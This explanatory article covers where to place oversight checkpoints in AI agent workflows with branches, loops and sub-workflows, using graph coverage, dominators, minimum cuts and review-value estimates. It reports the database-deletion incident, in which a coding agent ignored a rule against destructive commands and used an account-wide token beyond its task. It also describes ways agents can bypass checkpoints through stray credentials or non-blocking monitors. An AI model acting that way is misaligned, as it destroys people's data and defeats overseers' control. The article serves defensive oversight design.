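# Where to place oversight checkpoints in AI agent workflows with branches, merges, loops and nested sub-workflows

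## Agent workflows as graphs, and what a checkpoint does

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as searching files, running code, sending messages or editing records. Developers usually limit the order of those actions by writing a workflow, which defines the possible steps and the transitions between them. They increasingly build workflows with an orchestration framework, a software library that runs the steps and passes data between them. Where a wrong step could do lasting harm, the workflow can pause until a person or an automated reviewer makes a decision.

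Many workflows have no such stop. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that wiped a company's production database and every backup within seconds while trying to fix a configuration error. The agent's credential had too many privileges, and its workflow had no human confirmation step. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of workflows on the automation platform n8n, found that designers mostly connect the model's output to actions without an explicit human step in between. The study examined workflow files, which show the connections but cannot prove how much the model decides for itself on real inputs.

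### Steps, branches, merges and loops

A workflow graph represents a task as steps, called nodes, joined by arrows, called edges. An edge from A to B means B may follow A. Some frameworks have developers write the graph in code, and others offer a visual editor. Chen and colleagues find the same structure in both: steps that call a model or a tool, routers that select what runs next, loops, nested workflows, and steps that pause for human approval.

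A branch is one of several routes out of a step. When branches are exclusive, only one runs, as when a router picks a single route for a request. Parallel branches run together. Readers can't always distinguish the two kinds by the arrows alone. In LangGraph, an open-source framework from the company LangChain, ordinary edges that leave the same node start all their destinations at once. A conditional edge calls a function, which returns the next node or a list of nodes to run in parallel. LangChain advises against using both kinds of edge on one node, because both paths can then run. A developer who mistook the two edges for alternatives and put a review only on the riskier path would overlook that the other path can run as well.

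Mistakes like this are common. Chen and colleagues collected 783 workflow bugs from the public issue trackers of 13 frameworks and estimate that about three quarters of them can't be seen from the arrangement of nodes and edges. These bugs depend on how a step behaves, for instance on what happens when two parallel steps write to the same place. Placing reviews has to start with the graph, but the graph omits much of this behavior.

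A merge is a step where two or more branches meet. It combines several results if the branches ran in parallel, but receives only one if they were exclusive. A loop is a route that leads back to an earlier step, and each pass through it is an iteration. A sub-workflow is a complete workflow that appears as a single step in a larger one. The number of parallel branches can be unknown before the run. For example, LangGraph's Send function starts one copy of a node for each item in a list, and an earlier step may produce that list during the run.

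The graph shows what may happen, and a run is what did happen on one occasion. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) further distinguishes the reusable template, the structure that a particular run uses, and the trace, which records that run's states, actions, observations and costs. A rule such as "if retrieval fails, retry once" belongs to the template even if most runs never use it, while any retry that occurs belongs to the trace. For workflows whose structure stays the same from run to run, "graph" and "run" are enough. The difference between them matters a great deal for oversight because developers place reviews on the graph but reviewers do them during runs, where a single test step can execute nine times.

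### A software-maintenance agent

A fictional agent that maintains software has all of these parts. The numbers here are invented. The agent reads a request, and a router sends the request down one of three exclusive branches. In 60% of runs, the agent only writes an answer. In 30%, it writes a small fix, runs the tests, repairs the fix and retests if they fail, and publishes the fix once they pass. In the remaining 10%, three workers prepare a database change in parallel, a merge combines their results, and the agent calls a sub-workflow that applies the change to the live database. The sub-workflow takes four attempts on average, and a failed attempt may leave the change partly applied.

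Publishing the fix and applying the database change are the consequential actions, meaning steps that are hard to undo and do harm if they are wrong. Everything else the agent does is harmless or easy to discard. Each attempt at the database change counts as a separate consequential action, because a failed attempt can also do damage.

| Route | Runs per 1,000 requests | Consequential action | Times it happens per 1,000 requests |
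|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 600 | None | 0 |
| Small fix | 300 | Publishing the fix | 300 |
| Database change | 100 | Applying the change | About 400 |

The rarest route therefore accounts for more than half of the consequential actions.

### Checkpoints, saved state, monitors and limits

A checkpoint is a point where the workflow cannot continue until a person or an automated reviewer has approved, changed or rejected the work under review. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, use the word in nearly this sense, for review points where execution pauses to obtain human permission, clarification or other input. *Guarded Commits* (2026), on approvals for irreversible actions, uses "barrier" instead.

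Software documentation often uses "checkpoint" in a different sense. LangChain uses it for saved state, a stored copy of a run from which the run can resume. LangGraph stores one at the end of each super-step, a round in which every node due to run does so, in parallel if there are several. A graph of two steps in sequence leaves four copies: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each step. Saving these copies doesn't make the run wait for anybody. A workflow that has to wait for a person does need saved state to keep its place, but a workflow can also save state after every step without any review.

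A monitor watches a run without holding it up, and a single setting can determine whether a check is a monitor or a checkpoint. OpenAI's software for building agents includes guardrails, which are automated checks that can halt a run. By default, an input guardrail runs in parallel with the agent, and OpenAI cautions that the model may already have run tools by the time the guardrail triggers. In that mode, the guardrail is a monitor that can stop the run but cannot undo what the tools have done. If the developer turns parallel execution off, the guardrail finishes before the model starts, which makes it a checkpoint on the input. OpenAI recommends this blocking mode when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and the parallel mode when speed matters more than some wasted work.

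*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, lists three common forms of human intervention: approval before an action, review after it, and escalation when the system detects a sign of risk. Approval before an action is a checkpoint in the ordinary sense. Review after an action is a checkpoint only for later steps, so a reviewer can stop a bad draft from being published but cannot recall a payment. Escalation makes the checkpoint conditional. For example, one n8n workflow for processing invoices messages a reviewer and waits for a decision only when a case is ambiguous. This design depends on how well the system detects risk, because a harmful case that looks ordinary goes through without review.

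A limit is a fixed cap on iterations, time, money or actions, and it stops a loop regardless of what the loop has produced. LangGraph caps the number of super-steps in a run, by default at 10,007 in recent versions, and ends the run with an error when it exceeds the cap. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* illustrates the error with two nodes that each lead to the other and have no exit. Chen and colleagues use a similar pair of steps, "analyze" and "verify", to explain a real incident in which a single run cost $47,000 before anyone noticed, when a bounded run should have cost less than $50. A cap of 10,007 super-steps would let such a pair repeat about 5,000 times, so a limit offers protection only if it is low enough. LangChain also acknowledges that a complex but sound graph may reach the cap in normal operation, and no cap on iterations can prevent damage done in the first one.

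### How a framework pauses and resumes

In LangGraph, a developer pauses a run by calling the interrupt function inside a node with a message for the reviewer, such as the text of a proposed fix. LangGraph saves the run's state under an identifier called a thread ID and passes the message to the program that started the run. According to LangChain, the run then waits indefinitely. To continue, the program invokes the graph again with the same thread ID and a reply, which can be true for approval, false for rejection, or an edited version of the content. The interrupt call returns this reply, and the developer's code determines what happens next. If that code has no separate route for "false", a rejection changes nothing and the pause does not serve as an oversight checkpoint.

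When a node resumes after an interrupt, LangGraph runs the whole node again from its beginning, including any action that came before the interrupt. If the maintenance agent's publishing step created a release record and then asked for approval, it would create a second record once approved. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the interrupt or in a separate node, or to make them idempotent, so that repeating them has no further effect. It also advises them to look up outside facts again after a long wait, since prices, stock or policies may have changed since the reviewer saw them. The approval scope determines what an approval covers and how long it stays valid.

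Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes two other arrangements. For long waits, the workflow stops at a gate and can stay there for months without keeping the agent running. The developer can set a timeout, seven days in Cloudflare's example, and must then decide whether an unanswered request is rejected or sent to a more senior reviewer. For code that a model has written, the software pauses just before a marked tool call and records the exact method and arguments. After approval, it runs the same code again but takes the results of completed calls from a log, so those calls are not repeated. LangGraph can do something similar if the developer wraps individual operations as tasks, because it saves the results of completed tasks.

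Branches and nesting complicate how requests reach a reviewer and how replies return to the workflow. When several parallel branches pause at the same time, LangGraph gives each interrupt its own identifier, and the program must match each reply to the right identifier. In OpenAI's software, a tool call inside a nested agent can also require approval. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that the request surfaces on the outermost run, which resumes after the decision.

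Developers also put pauses in the wrong places. Among the bugs Chen and colleagues catalogue are human steps that come before any agent has produced work to confirm, and consecutive approvals with no router between them, so that every run needs both even when the second should be conditional. A well-placed pause can still fail if the agent has another way to act. *Guarded Commits* describes a coding agent whose work needs approval before it enters the main code base. If the agent holds a credential for the merge interface, it can call that interface without approval. The workflow has to confine the credential to a component that checks for approval first.

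### Three rules that fail outside a straight sequence

A rule such as "review every fifth step" is easy to state and follow in a workflow that runs from A to B to C and stops, but it gives odd results in the maintenance agent. If reading and routing the request count as one step, a small fix that passes its tests the first time takes four steps (read, write, test, publish), and the agent publishes it without review. Each further iteration adds a repair and a test, so publishing moves to step 6, 8, 10 and so on. A review every fifth step coincides with publishing only if the tests first pass in iteration 4, 9 or 14. With two iterations, the reviewer sees the final version of the fix at step 5, but with three, the agent repairs the fix again after that review.

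Parallel branches make even the step count ambiguous. If each of the three workers is a step, the fifth step of the database route is the merge. If the three together are one step, as in LangGraph's super-steps, the merge is the third step, the call to the sub-workflow is the fourth, and the outer graph never reaches a fifth. If the rule is to review "every third step" and each worker is counted as it finishes, the review falls on whichever worker finishes second, which can differ between runs. The agent needs a review on every route to publishing or to the database, however long the route is. This property is called path coverage, and *Agentproof* (2026) describes an automated check for it.

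Reviewing before the last step works on the small-fix route, because publishing comes last. But if a developer later added a closing message to the user after publishing, the review would move to a point where the fix was already public. The rule would also send 600 of every 1,000 reviews to runs that only write an answer. On the database route, the last step that matters is the successful attempt, and nobody can tell that an attempt is the last one until it has succeeded. By then, an average of three earlier attempts have acted on the database.

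The rule works worst where parallel branches can act on their own. If one of the three workers had permission to lock a table while preparing its part of the change, it would do so before the merge, and so before any review near the end of the run. Some graphs also have no single last step to put a review before. A LangGraph run ends when every node is inactive and no messages are in transit, and several branches may finish in the same round.

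"Review each step once" could mean one review per step in the graph or one review each time a step runs. The graph contains one step that applies the database change, but runs on that route perform it four times on average. One review per step in the graph means 100 reviews of database changes per 1,000 requests, and one review per attempt means about 400. The instruction is also ambiguous for the workers if the developer builds them as three copies of a single node.

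If the developer does not decide this, the framework's default applies. In LangGraph, an interrupt inside a node pauses the run each time a loop returns to that node, so a reviewer of the apply step would receive four requests on average. Replaying a run from an earlier saved state also triggers the interrupts after that point again. A checkpoint on the outer graph, just before the call to the sub-workflow, would produce a single request, but the reviewer would have to decide on all the attempts before seeing how any of them might fail.

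## Branches: checking every route to a consequential action

A workflow has path coverage if every route from its start to a consequential action passes at least one checkpoint. In the maintenance agent, a single checkpoint can cover both publishing and the database change if it is placed before their routes separate. Otherwise, each action needs its own checkpoint. Runs that only write an answer don't need one.

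A much weaker test checks only whether the graph contains a human step anywhere. The maintenance agent would pass if a person approved the written answers and nothing else, even though both consequential actions would go ahead without review. *Agentproof* includes both tests. When a developer requires a human step, the tool runs the weaker test by default. Path coverage is optional, and the developer has to list the sensitive tools to use it.

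### Finding an unguarded route

A program can test coverage by deleting every checkpoint and its arrows from the graph, then searching from the start along the remaining arrows and marking each step it reaches. Any consequential action it marks can be reached without passing a checkpoint. If the program also records which step led it to each new one, it can follow that record backward from the action and print the unguarded route.

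Deleting the checkpoints breaks every route that passes through one and leaves the others intact, so the search will find a route to the action if any route avoids all the checkpoints. The search handles each step and arrow at most once, which keeps the work manageable even though the number of routes grows much faster than the number of steps. For example, ten two-way branches in a row produce 1,024 routes through about 30 steps.

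Suppose the maintenance agent has one checkpoint, just before publishing. With that checkpoint deleted, the search reaches the fix and its tests but not publishing. It also reaches the database, and it prints a route like this one: read the request, route it, first worker, merge, call the sub-workflow, attempt the change. Similar routes run through the other two workers. One checkpoint after the merge blocks all three, but a single repair isn't always enough, so a developer should run the search again after each one.

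A workflow can pass this search and still let through work that nobody approved. If a checkpoint's "rejected" arrow leads to publishing, deleting the checkpoint also deletes that arrow, so the search misses the fault. A second search, starting from wherever the rejection arrow leads and with the checkpoints still deleted, finds it. A rejected fix that goes back for repair passes this second search because it has to cross the checkpoint again before publishing.

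A step that changes the work after its review causes a similar problem. In a loop that drafts, reviews and refines, the last refinement can leave the loop unreviewed, even though the route passed through the reviewer earlier. Chen and colleagues found an open-source workflow that returned its final refinement without review, and the maintainers fixed the problem. Searching for unreviewed routes from every step that can change the work, as well as from the start, would expose such a gap. A loop can also repeat an action after a single approval, even when every route includes a review. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of runaway agents, notes that earlier analysis tools did not check whether such repetition has an effective limit.

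### Steps that no route can avoid

A single checkpoint covers an action only if it sits at a step that every route to the action must pass. In graph theory, such a step is called a dominator of the action. Every step dominates itself, so a review immediately before the action also qualifies. Compilers use dominators to work out which parts of a program must run before others.

The table lists the dominators of the maintenance agent's two consequential actions, along with the average number of times a run visits each step.

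| Step | Expected visits per run | Dominates publishing | Dominates the database change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Route the request | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Write the answer | 0.6 | No | No |
| Write the fix | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Test the fix | 0.3 or more | Yes | No |
| Repair the fix | Depends on how often tests fail | No | No |
| Publish the fix | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Each of the three workers | 0.1 | No | No |
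| Merge the workers' results | 0.1 | No | Yes |
| Call the sub-workflow | 0.1 | No | Yes |
| Attempt the database change | 0.4 | No | Yes |

The repair step does not dominate publishing, because a fix can pass its tests the first time and skip repair. None of the workers dominates the database change, because the graph also has a route to it through each of the others. All three workers run, but in a review inside one of them, the reviewer would see only that worker's part of the change.

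The dominators of an action always form a single sequence from the start to the action, so a developer can read them backward from the action to look for the latest point where a review is practical. The only steps that dominate both actions are reading and routing the request. A single checkpoint covering both would have to go there, and it would interrupt every run.

A new arrow can remove some of an existing step's dominators. Suppose a developer later lets the router send urgent security patches straight to publishing. Writing and testing then no longer dominate the publishing step, so a checkpoint after the tests, which used to cover every fix, would miss the urgent ones. A checkpoint directly before publishing would still cover them all. This is a good reason to prefer late positions and to repeat the coverage test whenever the graph changes.

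### The cheapest full coverage

There is usually more than one set of checkpoints that covers every route, and these sets can differ greatly in how much review effort they require. For each step, let *n* be the expected number of visits per run and *c* the effort one review takes there. A checkpoint at that step then requires an average effort of *n* × *c* per run, and the total for a set is the sum of these products.

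The sum is valid even for steps that a run visits repeatedly. Expected values add whether or not the quantities depend on each other, so the sum holds even though a run with many database attempts has no published fix. The number of attempts in the sub-workflow can also vary, say from one to ten, as long as the average is four. This variation matters for staffing, though, because a run with ten attempts sends ten requests to the same reviewers.

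The best full coverage is the set of steps with the lowest total weight that interrupts every route to a consequential action. In graph theory, this set is called a minimum-weight vertex cut, and a standard calculation finds it without listing the routes. The calculation treats the graph as a network of pipes. It splits each step into an entrance and an exit, joined by a pipe whose capacity is the step's weight, *n* × *c*. If a step can't be reviewed, its pipe has unlimited capacity, as do the pipes that replace the original arrows. All the consequential actions are then connected to one artificial endpoint. The largest possible flow from the start to this endpoint equals the total weight of the minimum cut, and the checkpoints belong at the steps whose pipes form the bottleneck.

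*PACE* (2026), a system that restricts agents' tool calls, applies the same theorem to a graph of the information behind each call. It cuts arrows instead of steps. It connects the sources to an artificial start and the targets to an artificial end, and gives these connections unlimited capacity so that the minimum cut never includes them. According to the paper, an optimal cut may not be useful. For calls that the model itself has chosen, it is rarely possible to cut anywhere other than directly before the tool at a lower total capacity.

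If every review in the maintenance agent costs one unit, the main options compare as follows.

| Position of the checkpoints | Expected reviews per run | Reviews per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| On every request | 1 | 1,000 |
| Before publishing and before the database sub-workflow | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 400 |
| Before publishing and before each attempt inside the sub-workflow | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 700 |

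Covering every route here takes an average of at least 0.4 reviews per run, because 40% of runs perform a consequential action and each of those runs needs at least one review. The flow calculation gives the same minimum, with 0.3 units flowing to publishing and 0.1 to the database.

These weights come from runs without the new checkpoints, and adding the checkpoints can change them. If reviewers send back one fix in five, and each corrected fix has the same chance of being sent back, the expected number of reviews before publishing rises from 0.3 to 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. A developer who takes visit counts from old logs will therefore underestimate the review load, unless a rejection ends the run.

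### What the cheapest cut ignores

The calculation counts whether a checkpoint exists but ignores its miss rate. Suppose 2% of the fixes in the example are harmful, or 6 in every 1,000 requests, and the reviewer misses one in five of them. On average, 1.2 harmful fixes per 1,000 requests would still reach the public. A second reviewer with the same miss rate, whose mistakes were independent of the first's, would reduce this to 0.24 but add 0.3 reviews per run. The cheapest cut would never include the second reviewer, because the first already completes the coverage. Because the calculation ignores the miss rate, it would also select a nearly useless automated check over a careful person whenever the automated check costs less.

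The calculation also ignores how much a reviewer can see. Writing the fix and publishing it both have 0.3 expected visits, so it rates a checkpoint at either step as equally good. But the reviewer has only a request and perhaps a plan before the agent writes the fix, and has the finished fix and its test results before the agent publishes it. When several cuts tie for the minimum, one always lies closest to the actions, and the same flow calculation can find it by searching backward from the endpoint. In the example, that cut has its checkpoints before publishing and before the call to the sub-workflow.

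Choosing the latest tied cut doesn't help when an earlier cut has a lower total. Suppose a review of the database change needs a specialist and takes eight units, while a quick look at an incoming request takes half a unit. The two late checkpoints would then take 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 units per run, and a quick look at every request would take 0.5. Full coverage with the lowest total would therefore mean approving actions before anyone knows their details. If that is unacceptable, the developer has to rule out the early positions by giving them unlimited capacity.

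Reviewing each database attempt separately adds 0.3 reviews per run, but it lets the reviewer take earlier failures into account. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on how much damage a failed attempt can do, which the calculation doesn't include.

### An automated check before deployment

*Agentproof*, published in March 2026, presents a tool that lets developers run the coverage search before a workflow goes live. The tool extracts the workflow's graph from code written in any of four frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit) and translates it into a common form. It labels each node by type, such as model call, tool, router, human step or sub-workflow, and each arrow as direct, conditional, parallel or part of a loop. For nodes that call tools, it also records the tools' names.

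The tool then runs six structural checks:

- whether the start leads to every exit
- whether every step that a run can reach leads on to some exit
- whether any step other than an exit has no outgoing arrow
- whether all the arrows out of a router are conditional
- whether the graph contains a human step, or optionally whether human steps cover every route to the listed tools
- whether every tool node declares its tools

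When a check fails, the tool usually prints a path to the fault. In one test case, an email agent's developer added a drafting step for normal messages but forgot to connect it to the sending step. The agent stops without an error after drafting, but only for normal messages, so a test with urgent messages would not reveal the problem.

*Agentproof* can also check temporal rules, which are rules about the order of events, such as that a review must follow a draft. The tool turns each rule into a small set of states, such as "idle", "waiting for a review" and "violated", then searches the reachable combinations of workflow step and state. If any of them includes "violated", some route through the graph breaks the rule. The tool can use the same states to track events during a live run.

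One of the paper's example rules is named "deploy approval", but it requires an approval after a deployment. Under the paper's definition of this rule type, the rule is violated only if a second deployment comes before the approval, so a workflow that deploys once and never requests approval would pass. The rule language has no operators for checking what happened before an event. The coverage search is a more direct way to check that approval comes before an action.

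The authors tested the tool on 18 workflows they wrote themselves, with between 5 and 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects, including two dead ends and a brainstorming agent that could never finish. Ten had no human step. On artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes, the structural checks took about 105 milliseconds, which is fast enough to run them on every change.

The collection was built to contain typical mistakes, so these counts show what the tool can detect. They are not defect rates for deployed systems, and the paper doesn't present them that way. Many of the ten missing human steps may be harmless. The paper reports a precision of 0.75 for this check with one false alarm, which implies that only three are clear faults and the other six are debatable. The count also comes from the weaker existence test, so it doesn't show whether the human steps in the remaining eight workflows cover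 every route to a sensitive tool.

### Whether the graph shows enough

Any search of this kind depends on how accurately the graph represents the workflow. Because the search follows every arrow, it won't overlook a route that appears in the graph, but it can miss one that the graph omits. It can also raise false alarms, since it follows branches that can never run because of a condition in the code. The *Agentproof* study did not measure how many false alarms this causes.

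A false alarm about a branch that never runs is easy to resolve. The developer can delete the branch or put a checkpoint on it, which adds no review load because its expected number of visits is zero. False alarms about combinations of branches are harder to resolve. Two arrows may each be used regularly even though no single run can take both, and a checkpoint that covers the impossible combination may interrupt many legitimate runs.

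Mistakes about what counts as a human step can be more serious. In LangGraph workflows, *Agentproof* recognizes human steps by the word "human" in the node's name. It therefore treats a real review called "manager_approval" as a model call and raises a false alarm. A node called "humanize_reply", in which a model makes a text sound friendlier, would count as a human review and could hide an unguarded route. The planned fix is to look for LangGraph's interrupt markers instead, and *Agentproof* describes an explicit label from the developer as the most reliable method. *Agentproof* tested its translation from code to graph on 27 small examples, so its accuracy on ordinary projects is unknown.

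The larger question is how many faults leave the arrows intact. Chen and colleagues found 783 workflow bugs, in six categories, among 861 issue reports. Many of these bugs can disable or bypass an oversight checkpoint.

| Category | What goes wrong | Possible effect on a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | A step never becomes ready, or a loop has no exit | The review never happens, or the reviewer receives endless requests |
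| Broken data handoffs | A step sends something that the next step can't accept | The result of a safety check reaches no later step |
| Misrouted dispatch | A route leads to a step that doesn't exist, or a branch runs although the router did not choose it | An unreviewed branch runs beside the reviewed one |
| Corrupted shared state | Parallel steps overwrite each other's data | One branch's approval replaces another's |
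| Unwired sub-workflows | A nested workflow doesn't receive an input it needs | The nested workflow waits for a reply that never arrives |
| Role and interrupt violations | A step has powers beyond its role, or a human step comes at the wrong point | A coordinating agent acts directly, or a person approves before there is anything to see |

Several of these effects have occurred in real code. In a sample workflow for Microsoft's Agent Framework, one step produced a verdict on an attempted jailbreak (a prompt meant to defeat a model's safeguards), but no later step could accept the verdict. In one open-source project, runs shared a storage slot for their identifiers, so an approval could resume the wrong run. In another, parallel branches used the same slot for human responses. Any of these bugs can occur in a graph with full path coverage.

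Chen and colleagues built an analyzer called APSIS to find such faults before deployment. It adds information about behavior to the graph, such as which inputs a step requires and how the framework combines simultaneous writes, then compares the result with patterns for known bugs. In a test on 135 faulty workflows and their repaired versions, APSIS detected 84% of the faulty ones, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The frameworks' own validators detected none. Language models given the same workflows detected 77% to 88% of the faulty ones but also flagged about half to two thirds of the repaired versions.

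The results suggest that checking the arrows alone is not enough, although how much this misses depends on the measure. Three quarters of the collected bugs don't show in the wiring, yet APSIS found half of the 135 test cases using only its structural patterns. A structural analyzer that the team built with the code-search tool CodeQL found only 17%. The team counted only bugs that leave a trace in the workflow's definition, so the total excludes the model's errors of judgment.

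The precision figure would be lower in a collection where most workflows are sound. Half of the test cases were faulty, and APSIS raised a false alarm on 8% of the repaired ones. If 5 in every 100 workflows had a bug, APSIS would find about 4 of them and raise nearly 8 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in three would be correct. Still, outside the test, APSIS found 36 previously unknown bugs across more than 40 open-source projects, and the maintainers confirmed or fixed all of them.

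Developers need the coverage search as well as APSIS. The published APSIS patterns for human steps apply to workflows from visual editors and detect only badly ordered approvals, so a workflow that deletes data without any human step matches none of them. When the code doesn't specify where an arrow leads, developers should follow APSIS in assuming the worst, which in the coverage search means treating the arrow as a possible route to every consequential action. If the graph changes during a run, they need to repeat the search after each change.

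### The database deletion

The incident that Chen and colleagues cite as an example of a missing confirmation involved a route that searching a workflow diagram would not have found. It happened in late April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, the company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that the agent ran into a credentials problem during a routine task and deleted the database in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and rental businesses lost access to customer records and bookings.

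The agent seems to have had an instruction not to run destructive commands without the user's approval. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. A model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of why it acted, but the case shows the limit of an instruction, which relies on the model to stop. A checkpoint holds the action back even when the model tries to go ahead.

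Railway, the company that hosted the database, gives its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent a deletion command to Railway's API. The token was valid for the whole Railway account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project or environment. The deletion took effect immediately and nobody could undo it. A person who deleted the same data through Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it.

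Two routes therefore led to the same action, and only one was protected. A graph of the agent's intended task would not have shown the unprotected route, because that route depended on a token that happened to be on the machine. A list of sensitive tools might have missed it too, because an agent that can run any command can delete a database with one general tool whose name doesn't mention deletion. For a coverage search to be meaningful, the developer has to mark steps by what their credentials allow them to do.

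Limiting the token would have removed some of these hidden routes, and protection at the destination can cover the rest. *Guarded Commits* distinguishes controls on commands, such as permission prompts and lists of allowed commands, from controls on the system the command would change, such as rules that protect a code repository's main branch. A control on commands covers only the routes where somebody has installed it. If the database service enforces the check whenever it receives a deletion request, the check covers every route through that service, including routes missing from the workflow graph. In graph terms, the check dominates the action because it is placed at the action's own node.

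Railway added a delay instead of an approval step. Deletions through the programming interface now also take effect after 48 hours, and the company has delayed the deletion of backups too. Crane said that the agent had deleted all the backups, while Abdelwahab writes that the command made them look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Two days after the incident, Crane confirmed that Railway had recovered the data. The delay lets people reverse a deletion if they notice it within 48 hours, but it does not make the agent wait for a decision.

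## Choosing which steps to check when reviews are limited

Path coverage sets a minimum, but a developer can't use it to decide where an extra review would do the most good or which reviews to drop when reviewers can't keep up. Both decisions depend on how much each checkpoint is worth.

### The value of a checkpoint

A checkpoint is worth the harm it prevents minus the effort it takes. Five quantities determine this value:

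- *r*, the chance that a run reaches the step
- *p*, the chance that the work there contains an error nobody has caught yet
- *d*, the chance that the reviewer catches such an error, which is one minus the miss rate
- *L*, the loss that catching it averts
- *c*, the cost of one review

The expected value per run is *r* × *p* × *d* × *L* − *r* × *c*. The second term includes *r* because nobody has to review a step that the run never reaches. Since *r* appears in both terms, it affects the size of the gain or loss but not whether a review is worthwhile. A review is worthwhile whenever *p* × *d* × *L* exceeds *c*, even if runs rarely reach the step.

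The table applies the formula to the maintenance agent. One review costs one unit, and the reviewer misses 20% of errors. The error rates and losses are invented.

| Work under review | *r* | *p* | *L* | Loss averted per review | Net value per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | 0.6 | 5% | 5 | 0.2 | −480 |
| Fix, before publishing | 0.3 | 2% | 500 | 8 | 2,100 |
| Database change, before the sub-workflow | 0.1 | 5% | 2,000 | 80 | 7,900 |

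The answers contain 30 of the 41 errors in every 1,000 requests, but reviewing them costs more than it saves because a wrong answer does little damage. A cheaper check could still be worthwhile. Yue and colleagues describe automated verifiers that can improve a weak workflow, such as unit tests and schema checkers, which test whether data has the right format. If an automated check cost 0.05 units per answer and caught half of the errors, it would prevent 0.125 units of damage per answer, more than twice its cost.

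When reviews are scarce, the team should rank steps by the loss averted per unit of review cost. If it can do only 250 reviews per 1,000 requests, it should review all 100 database changes and spend the other 150 reviews on fixes. That would leave 150 fixes to go public without review, so the team would have to give up path coverage, find more reviewers or publish fewer fixes. One more review would avert 8 units of loss, so the team should be willing to pay up to that much for it.

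The loss, *L*, is often the hardest quantity to estimate. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* for concentrating attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, and where an action affects people other than the user who delegated it. Uncertainty raises *p*, and irreversibility raises *L*. *L* should also include losses to other people, even if neither the developer nor the user bears them. A checkpoint placed after a payment has an *L* close to zero.

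Public documents rarely give enough detail to evaluate decisions about where to place checkpoints. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, technical documents and other public sources on agents. Of these, 40 clearly described the agent's access to tools, but only 6 clearly described where the checkpoints were. The systems may have checkpoints that the documents don't disclose.

### Several checkpoints on one route

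Checkpoints on the same route partly duplicate each other. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors, the first stops 80% of all errors and the second stops only another 16%, even if their misses are independent. If they always miss the same errors, the second reviewer stops no additional ones.

The first reviewer before publishing averts 8 units of loss per fix. A second, independent reviewer would avert another 1.6 units and cost 1 unit, so the second review is barely worthwhile. If the second reviewer caught only half of the errors the first had missed, the benefit would fall to 1 unit and the review would break even.

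Two checkpoints at different steps overlap less, because the later one also catches errors that arise between them. Suppose three quarters of the harmful fixes are already harmful when the agent first writes them, and later repairs make the rest harmful. A rejection at either checkpoint ends the run.

| Checkpoints on the small-fix route | Loss averted per fix | Review cost per fix | Net value per fix |
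|---|---|---|---|
| After writing | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Before publishing | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Both | 9.2 | 2 | 7.2 |

Taken separately, the two checkpoints have net values of 5 and 7, but together they are worth 7.2 rather than 12. A developer therefore shouldn't keep every step whose value is positive when calculated alone. One practical method is to add the most valuable checkpoint first, recalculate *p* at all the other steps, and repeat until no remaining checkpoint would add net value. This doesn't always find the best set, but with ten candidate steps a program can compare all 1,024 combinations.

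The table leaves out the work that early checkpoints save. If a reviewer rejects a fix right after the agent writes it, the fix doesn't have to be tested or repaired. If those steps take a lot of work, the saving should be included in the loss averted by the early review.

### Finding sensitive steps by fault injection

A developer can measure how much a step matters by deliberately damaging its output and seeing how the final result changes. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a system from Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin for running agent workflows, uses this method to decide where to put automated reviewers, called verifiers. These verifiers make extra model calls. In one type, a larger model criticizes an answer so that the original model can revise it. In another, the system samples several answers and takes the majority answer. A single verifier could make a step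 take up to 28.9 times as long and cost up to 53.2 times as much, so verifying every step would be expensive.

Each experiment started with a normal run to get a baseline answer. The researchers then introduced a fault at one step, reran everything downstream, and measured the effect on the accuracy of the final answer. About 53% of the faults replaced the step's output with a faulty one, 29% changed its instructions, and 19% removed some or all of the context from earlier steps. The researchers took these proportions from an earlier study of failures in multi-agent systems. A step's sensitivity is the average effect over all the faults. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero to keep chance variation out of the comparison.

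Across more than 100 workflow graphs and 15,000 runs, the last steps were the most sensitive, followed by the first steps. Errors in the middle did the least damage because later steps often corrected them. Misreading the task early could affect everything that followed. Steps with many inputs were more sensitive, but the number of outputs made little or no difference.

Sherlock's placement rule follows this ranking. Given a budget of *k* verifiers, it selects the last step, then the first, then the remaining steps, starting with those that have the most inputs. On the maintenance agent's database route, three verifiers would go to the database attempt, the reading of the request and the merge. The rule needs only the shape of the graph, so it also works on a workflow that a model has just generated. A separate component then chooses the type of verifier for each selected step by weighing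 the expected gain in accuracy against the cost, using relative weights that the user sets.

The sensitivity score measures how much a fault matters once it has occurred. The researchers drew faults from the same mix at every step, so the score can't show which steps go wrong most often, although the paper calls the high-scoring steps "error-prone." In the value formula, the score gives a rough idea of *L* but doesn't estimate *p*. The last step's high score is partly a result of the method, because replacing that step's output replaces the final answer.

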